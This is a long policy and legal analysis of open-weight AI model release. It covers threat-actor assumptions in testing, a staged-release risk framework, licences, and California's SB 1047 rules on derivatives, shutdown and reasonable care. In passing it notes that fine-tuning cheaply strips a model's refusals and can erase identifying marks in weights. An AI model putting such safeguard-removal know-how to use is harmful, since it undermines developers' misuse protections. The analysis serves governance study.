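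The results of such tests also depend heavily on which attacker the tester assumes. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave this vague and should state in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified several of these. Its model would have looked safer if the assumed attacker had been poorer, and might have looked more dangerous if the attacker had been a government laboratory. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

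Developers that host their models face this difficulty too. Zhang notes that Anthropic, which hosts its models, said the same month that it might soon be unable to clearly rule out the next level of danger. But a developer that publishes its weights cannot correct a wrong estimate after release, and its test reflects only the techniques testers knew at the time, while attackers keep improving theirs. It can meet a duty to run such a test, but the result won't support a guarantee.

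### What replaces control in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues approached the problem from the developer's side. They took an existing set of risk-management practices for frontier models in general, looked for the steps that fail once the weights are public, and proposed something else for each. The main changes, from their framework of November 2026, are these:

| Step | What a host can do | What a publisher of weights can do instead |
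|---|---|---|
| Set a danger threshold | Judge the model with its safeguards in place | Judge the strongest version that a well-resourced modifier could make, and set the threshold lower |
| Test before release | Test the system that customers will use | Test tampered versions, compare them with what is already available, and test again after any material change |
| Limit access | Check customers' identity; filter requests and answers | Open access in stages, starting with vetted testers |
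| Monitor use | Watch traffic on its own servers | Look at derivatives on public sites, at abuse of similar hosted models, and at shared incident reports |
| Correct a mistake | Repair or withdraw the model | Rely on platforms and other parties to limit the damage |

The substitutes get weaker from top to bottom. The first two can be as rigorous as anything a host does, and the last is hardly a substitute. Monitoring is in between. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights to make derivatives recognisable later, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision, can make current marks undetectable.

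The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model itself and for versions stripped of safeguards or trained to do harm. The developer restricts or stages the release of a yellow-zone model and suspends the release of a red-zone model. The green-zone condition is strict because the developer cannot count safeguards that a modifier can remove.

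Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staging. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While the model was still on its own servers, Z.AI had a host's full control over it and could act on what the testers found. Staging delays the release and lets defenders start work before the weights are public. It does nothing about misuse after that, and vetted partners are unlikely to behave like the people the developer is worried about.

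Several of the options for yellow-zone models, such as access for approved researchers only, are not open release. Tse and colleagues thus accept that some models may be too dangerous to publish, and a critic of frontier laws might count this as a concession from a company that publishes its models. But Tse and colleagues reach that view by assessing the danger, without any law requiring it, so a rule that stopped only those releases would require what they already recommend.

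The framework's weakness is that it gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. Tse and colleagues want developers to make an overall judgement, weighing the model's abilities, the likely attackers and the conditions of use against society's capacity to cope with an attack. Two honest developers could easily put the same model in different zones. The last factor is especially awkward because the answer could vary with how well prepared the receiving society is, but published weights reach every country at once. That would seem to make the least prepared country decisive.

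### Licences and use policies

A developer can also try to control use by legal means. A licence sets the terms on which others may copy and alter a model, and an acceptable use policy lists things they may not do with it, such as developing weapons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with a use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source software licence.

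Those licences are poorly suited to restrictions on use. The accepted definition of open source forbids licences from discriminating between fields of activity, and the popular Apache 2.0 licence grants broad rights without requiring the user to accept it. A developer that attaches a use policy to such a licence tries to restrict some of what the licence permits. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up nearly a fifth of the sample, but neither the licences nor the models' documentation pages mention it.

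Even a well-drafted policy may not bind anyone. A user generally has to agree to its terms or at least have fair notice of them, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that users must follow a link to read. Copyright may not help either. Chae and colleagues point out that it requires a human author, so weights produced by a training program may not qualify, although no court has settled the question. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload derivatives do not reliably carry over the original terms, so restrictions also tend to get lost.

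Some developers, including Meta with Llama, write the use policy into their own licence. This makes the restrictions more likely to hold up in court, and it probably influences companies that build products on the model, since they have lawyers and something to lose. It also gives the developer grounds for asking a platform to remove a derivative. But the developer still has to discover a breach and identify who committed it, and it usually can't do either when the model runs on a private machine. Someone planning a biological attack will not be deterred by a licence. These licences help tell honest users where the limits are and divide responsibility among businesses, but they do almost nothing to prevent the misuse that frontier laws address.

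### Two meanings of "cannot control"

Premise 2 is therefore right about use. But the developer still influences the harm that results, because it decided how capable the model would be, what it would learn about virology, whether to test altered versions, and whether to release it at all.

The value of this second kind of control depends on the danger. For specialist biological knowledge, filtering makes a modifier's work harder, but not prohibitively hard. For hacking, the developer may have no good way to remove the dangerous part of a useful skill, and its main choice is whether to release a model of that strength. The most durable measures have to go into the original training run, so a developer that first considers open release after the model is finished can't use them unless it pays to train the model again.

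This weakens the step from premise 2 to premise 3, because a developer can meet a duty that concerns the capability it releases, as long as the law does not require certainty. Whether filtering, testing and staging would count as reasonable care depends on how the law is drafted.

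## How SB 1047 treated modified models and shutdown

California's SB 1047 went through twelve versions between February and September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and people arguing about the bill were often describing different versions. The two provisions that mattered most for open weights determined who was responsible for a modified model and required developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators rewrote both several times. They eventually gave critics most of what they wanted on shutdown. They also freed small modifiers from any duties, but kept the original developer responsible for what those modifiers made.

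### From a safety determination to a compute line

The April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and later modification. A hazardous capability was an ability to make certain catastrophes much easier to cause, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could therefore do little to help a developer meet the test, because such experts would remove the refusals.

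The determination worked like the limited duty exemption described earlier, which later replaced it. A developer that could not make the determination needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from causing a catastrophe with the model or a derivative, and from using the model to create a derivative that caused one. It also had to set reasonable requirements for the developers of derivatives, and to keep reviewing its safeguards as reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. Even softened by the word "reasonably", that last duty is probably the closest the April text came to requiring something a publisher of weights cannot do, because people who run a model on their own machines can usually remove its safeguards.

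At this stage, the bill defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. Even if a second company had spent more on retraining a model than the original developer had spent on training it, the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. The second company would have had no comparable duties, because the bill placed them on the developer of the "nonderivative" model.

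One provision in the April text did suit open-weight developers. A developer could make the determination for a model that was no more capable in general than another model that already had a determination, and that would score lower on the relevant benchmarks. A company that published models somewhat behind the frontier could therefore have relied on a stronger competitor's determination, if any competitor had managed to make one.

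Later in April, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and kept the same standard. The June 5 text relaxed the standard to "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. It also set the first upper limit on what counted as a derivative, at 25% of the original model's training compute, the threshold that Howard criticised. Developers who released models that others could fine-tune had to give them enough information to calculate that threshold. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, summarised this as publishing the training compute so that people could divide it by four.

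The June 5 text was less clear about who was responsible for a model above the 25% threshold. Such a model was no longer a derivative, but it was a covered model (the bill's term for a model large enough to regulate) only if its training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The text did not specify whether the modifier had to count the original training towards those figures. If the original training did not count, it seems that nobody would have been responsible for some heavily modified models.

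Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed this in its analysis for the June 18 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power would become the developer of a new covered model, and responsibility would shift to them. Modifiers would no longer need to know how much computing power the original model had taken.

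The committee also removed the limited duty exemption, partly because it required developers to judge a model that did not yet exist. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this requirement a catch-22, although no developer had to claim the exemption. Removing it simplified the bill, but developers could no longer qualify for an exemption by relying on a competitor's stronger model.

A third change closed a loophole. Most of the duties did not apply to derivatives, and any copy was a derivative, so a company could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed to be exempt. The committee rewrote the duties to cover "covered models and covered model derivatives". It meant to include a company's own copies, but several of the rewritten duties were not limited to copies the company held, so they also covered copies held by others.

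### The committee's doubt and the $10 million floor

Under the threshold that the committee proposed in the same analysis, the original developer would be responsible for its model's safety after any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the minimum training compute for a covered model. The committee admitted that it was "not clear that this is possible". It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, a modifier could noticeably change a model with about 1/65,000,000 as much data as it was originally trained on.

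Critics had been making much the same point, but this committee supported the bill. The committee's answer was to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the compute threshold starting in 2027, as evidence accumulated about how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model dangerous.

In August the bill's author added a second test for modifiers, based on cost. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations. Earlier fine-tuning by other people would not count toward that threshold. This mattered because an open-weight model may already have been through an unknown amount of fine-tuning when someone downloads it. Calvin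 expected ordinary legal principles to deal with people who deliberately split up a large run to stay under the threshold.

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave another state agency the job of updating the compute thresholds, but that agency could not change the dollar amounts, including the $10 million figure. This protected small modifiers from a later regulator. It also meant that the agency could do little about the problem the committee had identified in June. Even if researchers had shown that $1,000 of fine-tuning could make a safe model dangerous, the agency could not have shifted responsibility to whoever spent the $1,000.

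### Full shutdown

The fear of a kill switch had some basis in the bill's early wording. The April 8 text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could be any individual, company or other private group. A developer without a positive safety determination had to be able to do this promptly. Read literally, the requirement covered copies on anyone's machine, which no publisher of weights can stop.

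The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, itself called this duty a "kill switch." It also said the state's Attorney General could ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, after a harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The drafters probably did not intend the literal meaning. Companies that ran large computing clusters also had a shutdown duty, so "a person" may have loosely meant whoever had to carry out the shutdown. The June 5 text supports this reading, because it replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or an operator of a computing cluster.

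The new wording still created a problem for open weights, because many people run open-weight models on rented machines in large data centres, and a copy running there was arguably in the possession of a cluster operator. An exception dealt with this by excluding models obtained under a licence that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis" and that the parties did not negotiate separately. This describes an ordinary open licence, which anyone can accept on the same terms, but few programmers would have recognised it from that wording. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were needlessly hard to interpret and did not go far enough, and it was clearly right on the first point.

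In June the privacy committee replaced all of this with a short list. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, a covered model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of into the model. An unmodified copy now counted as a derivative, so the duty did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer. But the entry for "a covered model" had no similar limit, so critics could still object to it. The California Legislature's comparison of the last two versions shows that by August 22 the drafters had added "controlled by a developer" to that entry as well. The August amendments also removed the explicit references to full shutdown and deletion from the list of court remedies.

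Lofgren's warning about a kill switch would have been a fair reading of the April text, but it does not apply to the bill the legislature passed. The final wording resolves the issue about as clearly as a statute can, and the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* matches Wiener's reply to her.

The bill still provided one way to stop copies held by others, through the companies that rented out computing power. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. The operator could have used this to stop a large customer's copy of an open-weight model without involving the company that had published it.

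### Two modifiers

The California Legislature passed the final version of the bill, the enrolled text, at the end of August, a month before the governor vetoed it. An example shows how that version would have divided responsibility.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million, and publishes the weights. The model passes both tests for a covered model. A small company then downloads it and spends $50,000 on fine-tuning. At mid-2024 prices this buys about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or one six-hundredth of the compute line. A large company downloads the same model and spends $15 million on fine-tuning it with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. (That is cheaper per operation than in mid-2024, so the example assumes that prices have fallen since the original training.)

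| Duty | Original developer, for the small company's copy | Small company | Large company, for its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety protocol and test for the risks of later modification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make harms traceable to the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | No | No | Yes, for copies it controls |
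| Be able to shut the model down | No | No | Yes, for copies it controls |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No | No | Yes, for copies it controls |

The large company passes both the compute test and the cost test, so it has created a new covered model and become its developer. It must write its safety protocol before it starts fine-tuning, and from 2026 it must hire an outside auditor every year. If it publishes its version, it is responsible for the cheap derivatives other people make from it. The original developer is mostly not responsible for the large company's model, although it must address in its own testing the possibility that somebody will use its weights to create a different covered model that is dangerous. Under the June 5 text, the threshold would have been a quarter of 2 × 10^26, or 5 × 10^25, so the large company's version would still have been a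 derivative and the original developer would have been responsible for it.

The small company has no obligations under the bill, even if it fine-tuned the model specifically to remove its refusals, though other laws would still apply. This was a gain for people who worried that SB 1047 would burden students, hospitals and start-ups that adapt open-weight models, since hardly any of them spend $10 million on a single round of fine-tuning.

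The original developer also benefited, because the enrolled text limited several of its duties to derivatives "controlled by the developer". This answers two complaints described earlier. Ng had quoted the duty to protect against misuse and unsafe modification as covering "all covered model derivatives", but in the enrolled text that phrase is followed by "controlled by the developer". The Chamber of Progress had objected to reporting incidents that involved derivatives, and the final reporting duty did not cover derivatives on other people's machines.

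But the first three duties in the table had no such limit. Before release, the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any derivatives from causing a catastrophe or materially helping someone cause one. It could not release the model if the risk from derivatives was unreasonable. The duty to make harms traceable would also have been awkward, because ordinary fine-tuning can easily erase identifying marks in a model's weights.

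So the carve-out did little about the case that most concerned critics, in which somebody cheaply removes a model's safeguards and then uses it to do serious harm. Such attacks cost so little that the original developer would have remained responsible for practically all of them. The developer could not have used its licence to pass on that responsibility either, because the enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to somebody else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

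This arrangement has a reasonable defence. A person who wants to build a weapon will not write a safety protocol, so giving that person the duty protects nobody. Before release, only the original developer can find out how dangerous its model could become. If any small alteration transferred responsibility, a developer could escape it by waiting for someone else to make one.

The same threshold determined both when a modifier took on duties and when the original developer was free of them, so moving it would not have removed the difficulty. A $50,000 threshold would have left the original developer with less to answer for, but thousands of small companies would have needed safety protocols and annual audits. Legislators could have set two separate thresholds and exempted both parties in between, but then nobody would have had a duty concerning the models in that gap. The sponsors chose to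 protect small modifiers and relied on the standard of reasonable care to keep the original developer's burden tolerable.

### The word "exceeds"

The table follows the sponsors' account of the bill, in which a derivative is any copy or modified version of a covered model. The definition in the California Legislature's enrolled text is different. For fine-tuned models, it covers a copy that somebody has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out cheap fine-tunes, including the small company's. The two definitions would then sort fine-tuned copies like this:

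| Computing power used in fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | New covered model |

The drafters cannot have wanted this. At mid-2024 prices, $10 million bought about 10^25 FLOP, so fine-tuned copies would have counted as derivatives only if the fine-tuning took between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If computing power had become three times cheaper, no fine-tuned copy would have counted, because spending more than $10 million would have meant exceeding 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

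The bill's history suggests a drafting error. When the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the bill in July, the definition of a derivative had a compute threshold but no dollar figure. The dollar figure was in place by August 22, after the amendments that created the $10 million threshold. The drafters probably copied the phrase from the definition of a covered model, where "exceeds" makes sense because a modifier has to exceed both thresholds to become a developer. To cover everyone else, the definition of a derivative should have included any copy that fell short of either threshold. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also assumed that a fine-tuned model remained a derivative until it exceeded the compute threshold.

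A developer sued over a cheap fine-tune could still have relied on the literal wording of the definition. The Attorney General could have replied that courts sometimes depart from a statute's literal meaning when it leads to absurd results. The Attorney General could also have cited another part of the same definition, which covered any copy "combined with other software". That describes nearly every model in use, but reading it so broadly would have left the clause about fine-tuning with little effect.

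Even under the literal reading, the developer would have had to consider cheap fine-tuning. Its safety protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum cost. The developer also had to assess whether the covered model itself could materially enable a catastrophe, and a model that anyone can make dangerous for $50,000 arguably can. A developer that relied on the literal wording would have been counting on a court to hold it responsible for a $20 million fine-tune but not for a $50,000 one.

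## Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Whether SB 1047 amounted to a de facto ban on open-weight releases depends largely on what its terms "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" require of a company that is responsible for other people's changes to its model and cannot recall the model after release.

### From assurance to care

Until August 2024, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model and its derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", its term for the catastrophes it aimed to prevent. Developers had to vouch for the outcome but not guarantee it, though many critics read the phrase as a guarantee. The August amendments replaced it with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. Under the new wording, a developer had to take the care a reasonable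 person would have taken in its situation. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury that Ng had objected to.

The final bill, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), imposed this duty at two stages. Before training, the developer had to take reasonable care to adopt appropriate measures against unreasonable risks, including risks from derivatives. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make harmful actions traceable to the model "to the extent reasonably possible".

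Under the new wording, a publisher of weights could comply, despite the claim that this was impossible. For instance, a developer that did what was feasible to make its model traceable would have complied even if somebody later erased the identifying mark. Mowshowitz contrasts this with AB 3211, another California bill of that year, which he says called for 99% reliable watermarks. Likewise, a developer would not have broken the law merely because a stranger removed its model's trained refusals, but it would have had to take that possibility into account when choosing its precautions.

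A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered four things:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- whether it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could do well on all four and still lose. The third could count against open-weight developers, because most developers of similarly powerful models would host them, and their protocols include monitoring and account checks. A court might accept that a developer that publishes its weights cannot do these things, or it might judge that developer's protocol inferior.

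Following common industry practice would not have been a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable practice, not merely by what is common. Voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can therefore carry legal weight even if few companies follow them.

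### The ban on releasing an unreasonable risk

A separate clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model or derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause did not mention care. Unlike the duties of care, which concern the developer's conduct, the ban concerns the risk that remains after the developer has acted.

Suppose a developer filters its training data and gives skilled testers a generous budget. The testers find that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning enables the model to give competent guidance on making a pathogen, and nobody knows how to prevent this. The ban would stop the developer from publishing the weights, even though its conduct so far may have been exemplary. If another developer skips its tests and publishes a model that turns out to be harmless, it has broken its duty to test but not the ban.

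The bill did not define unreasonable risk, and its four factors applied only to reasonable care. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which does little to clarify the term. The clause also did not specify whether the developer must have been able to discover the risk before release. A court would probably have judged the risk by what people could have known at the time, because another part of the bill described the developer's duty as taking reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. But a harsher reading was possible, and it would have mattered most for open weights, since attackers may find better ways to exploit a model after the developer has lost control of it.

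The ban may have added less to existing law than it seems to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, argues that negligence law covers only how carefully someone carries out an activity, not whether they should carry it out at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how negligence applies to AI developers. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case, that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot play without substantial risk.

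On this view, releasing a model can be negligent even if the developer tested it well. If Ramakrishnan is right, deleting the ban from SB 1047 would not have made it legally safe to publish a model that failed the ban's test. A plaintiff would have had to wait for harm before suing for negligence, whereas the bill let the Attorney General ask a court for an order beforehand.

### Limits on liability

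One limit on a careless developer's liability is that negligence law covers only risks the developer could have foreseen. Ramakrishnan notes that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer will struggle to foresee, or insure against, every way people might misuse it. This limit could protect a developer from liability for a strange accident, but it would do little in the cases that frontier laws address. The large developers have publicly promised to guard against biological and cyber misuse, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable.

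A developer might also argue that a criminal who defeats a model's safeguards has committed a *novus actus interveniens*, a later act that breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only against sophisticated attacks, so that developers could not rely on it after building weak safeguards. Removing an open-weight model's refusals is cheap and well documented, so the defence would usually fail on that view.

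Existing law is divided on whether a defendant must guard against other people's misconduct. According to the Restatement, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow, someone else's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. But judges have often ruled that ordinary sellers owe no duty over what their customers do. Car dealers, for instance, need not check that buyers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan discusses both views and thinks developers should have some liability for misuse, but does not try to settle how much. SB 1047 would have largely settled whether developers of covered models owed the state a duty, because it expressly included harms that a model "materially enabled"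 others to cause.

Those words also narrowed the duty. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer has not materially enabled the harm. The sponsors' summary described this as a "but-for" test, in which a judge asks whether the criminal would have caused the harm anyway. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore not normally be liable if an attacker used it to draft emails or tidy up code during an attack.

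In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must also show that the carelessness itself caused the harm. If a developer skipped a test, the victim has to show that running it would have changed the outcome, perhaps by leading the company to withhold the model. This can be very hard to prove. Ramakrishnan argues that judges often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court held in 1998 that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a court could infer that the act caused the accident.

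A more basic problem with open weights is proving which model an attacker used when no host has a log of the requests. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier kind of release, because victims will find it harder to trace the harm. He thinks negligence law partly corrects for this, since a developer that chose the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to be found careless. Strict liability would not correct for it. The traceability duty in SB 1047 addressed the same problem, but only as far as current marking techniques allow.

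The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Before the August amendments narrowed it, the exclusion covered publicly accessible information without mentioning ordinary people. Calvin's example was a model that helps somebody release a biological weapon by piecing together obscure virology papers, as an expert could. The harm would count even if all the papers were public, because an ordinary person could not have pieced them together.

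### Equally capable models already in circulation

These limits make a developer responsible mainly for the risk its release adds, so a developer whose model only matches others already available can argue that its release made no difference.

SB 1047's exclusion for public information, however, applied only if the information was available from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Suppose somebody gets dangerous instructions from a newly published model, and an older open-weight model would have given an ordinary user the same instructions. The exclusion would have applied if the older model was too small or too cheap for the bill to cover, but not if the bill covered both models. Presumably the drafters did not want large developers to excuse themselves by pointing to one another.

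The newer model's developer could still have argued under the but-for test that the attacker would otherwise have used the older model. But the older model's developer could have made the same argument about the newer model, and a court might have been reluctant to accept an argument that left neither developer responsible.

Ramakrishnan expects the case for publishing model weights to grow stronger as capable models spread. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that once many such models are available, publishing another might help defenders find and fix weaknesses more than it helps attackers. He adds that nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence.

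A standard based on marginal risk would be strictest for the first developer to release an open-weight model at a new level of capability and easier for those that follow, so it would not keep open-weight models at a fixed level. Each developer would have a reason to let another go first, perhaps a foreign company with little to fear from an American court. The standard also would not prevent small increases in risk from adding up, because each release would pass when a court considered it alone.

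### A worked example

Some legal scholars express negligence as a formula. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that this definition is debated, and juries do not usually get instructions in this form. But it does show what a dispute over open weights would be about.

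The following numbers are all invented. A developer has trained a model that could help somebody cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The precaution is to host the model instead of publishing its weights. Hosting would cost the developer $200 million in business it hoped to gain from publishing. Everyone else would lose $2 billion in benefits from research, competition and privacy. P is the extra probability of the catastrophe if the developer publishes instead of hosting.

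| Added probability (P) | Expected loss (P × L) | If B is the developer's loss only ($200 million) | If B includes the public's loss ($2.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | Publishing is reasonable | Publishing is reasonable |
| 1% | $1 billion | Publishing is negligent | Publishing is reasonable |
| 5% | $5 billion | Publishing is negligent | Publishing is negligent |

The answer changes at a probability of 0.2% if only the developer's loss counts, and at 2.2% if the public's loss counts too. No existing test can tell these probabilities apart. Tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss measure what an altered model can do, and turning that measurement into a probability requires guesses about how many people want to cause a catastrophe and what else might stop them. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, which is enough to change the answer.

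Now suppose that a similar model is already public and the chance of a catastrophe is already 1%. Publishing the second model raises that chance to 1.05%, an increase of only 0.05 percentage points, and adds $50 million to the expected loss. Publishing is reasonable by either measure.

Cheaper precautions also change the result. Suppose the second model does not exist, publishing would add 1%, and filtering the training data would cost $10 million and cut this to 0.4%. Filtering prevents $600 million in expected losses, so omitting it would be plainly negligent. Once the developer has filtered the data, hosting would prevent only the remaining $400 million. That still exceeds the developer's own loss of $200 million but is far below the total of $2.2 billion. Better safeguards thus make it easier to publish lawfully, which is the incentive a legislator would want.

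### Whether public benefits count

Much depends on whether a court would include the $2 billion. Mowshowitz is confident that reasonable care balances costs against benefits, unlike the standard for nuclear power, which he says requires as much safety as can reasonably be achieved. Ramakrishnan considers this balancing one of negligence law's main advantages over strict liability, because a developer that must pay for all the harm from its models but collects only part of the benefit will hold back models that would make society better off. He cites an older version of the Restatement that weighs the size of a risk against the social utility of the defendant's conduct.

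Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away may be generous and useful but does not remove the usual reasons for requiring care. He traces the belief that open-source developers deserve special treatment to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that people could not sue charities for the harm they did. His view is compatible with Ramakrishnan's argument that public benefits affect what the duty of care requires, since they can do so without exempting a developer from the duty.

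In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) supports an exemption for non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems, though he accepts that it may increase misuse. The exemption would not help most developers of the largest open-weight models, because they are commercially motivated companies that do not release their training data.

SB 1047 did not list public benefits among its four factors, but it did not exclude them. A court familiar with negligence law would probably have considered these benefits, but no developer could have been sure how much weight the court would give them.

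### What cautious lawyers would advise

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, made the best case that this uncertainty would be enough to stop open releases. He wrote in July 2024, when the bill still required reasonable assurance, but most of his argument does not depend on that wording. If somebody used an altered Llama in a major cyberattack, Meta could argue that the model's benefits made the risk reasonable, but Lee thought it hard to predict whether a court would agree. Large companies tend to be cautious, and when one reading of a law exposes a client to millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer will advise avoiding the risk. For Meta, that would mean not publishing any model above the bill's thresholds.

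Lee compared such models to trucks, much as Ng compared them to electric motors. Somebody can turn a truck into a bomb by filling it with fertiliser and diesel fuel. If the law required manufacturers to certify that nobody would use their trucks this way, they might not be able to, and it would be crazy to get rid of trucks for that reason.

The comparison with trucks is a strong objection to requiring a guarantee, but a weaker one to requiring reasonable care. A truck maker can show that trucks are very useful, that very few are used as bombs, and that a bomber who couldn't get one make of truck would use another. A developer could make much the same case for a model similar to those already available, but not for the first open-weight model to give novices serious help with a biological weapon. Anthrax might be a closer comparison for that model.

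Lee's point about lawyers is stronger than the one about trucks, and it holds even if courts weigh the benefits correctly most of the time. In the invented example, publishing is reasonable when the added probability of catastrophe is 1% and the public's losses are counted. Suppose the developer's lawyers think there is still a one in four chance that, after a catastrophe, a court would find publication unreasonable. The expected damages are then 1% × 25% × $100 billion, or $250 million, which exceeds the $200 million the developer hoped to gain. So it keeps the weights, and the public loses $2 billion in benefits to avoid $1 billion in expected harm. The developer's choice is sensible because it would have to pay for a court's mistake without receiving any of the public's gains.

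This calculation assumes the developer could pay $100 billion. A start-up worth $1 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected damages would be at most $2.5 million and it would probably publish. Uncertain liability therefore most discourages the richest companies, which can best afford safety work.

The bill's own fines were small compared with potential damages, which were not capped. The Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could be no more than $10 million.

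Ramakrishnan accepts that even negligence law could discourage useful releases, because of legal costs and mistaken verdicts. He proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early by ruling either that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find carelessness or causation. Under SB 1047, a judge could still have made the second ruling, but would have had little room to make the first, because the legislature would already have created the duty.

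### "They should have been stopped"

The bill's supporters replied that developers already had to take reasonable care. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and the duty covers how a developer builds, stores and releases its systems. Another Lawfare article notes that courts can hear negligence claims without a statute like SB 1047. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* likewise describes tort liability as applying unless a law removes it.

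Mowshowitz used this point against the critics, arguing that SB 1047 could hardly be what ended open-weight releases. The bill did not stop releases that would pass the test of reasonable care, and developers whose releases would fail it were already exposed to ruinous lawsuits.

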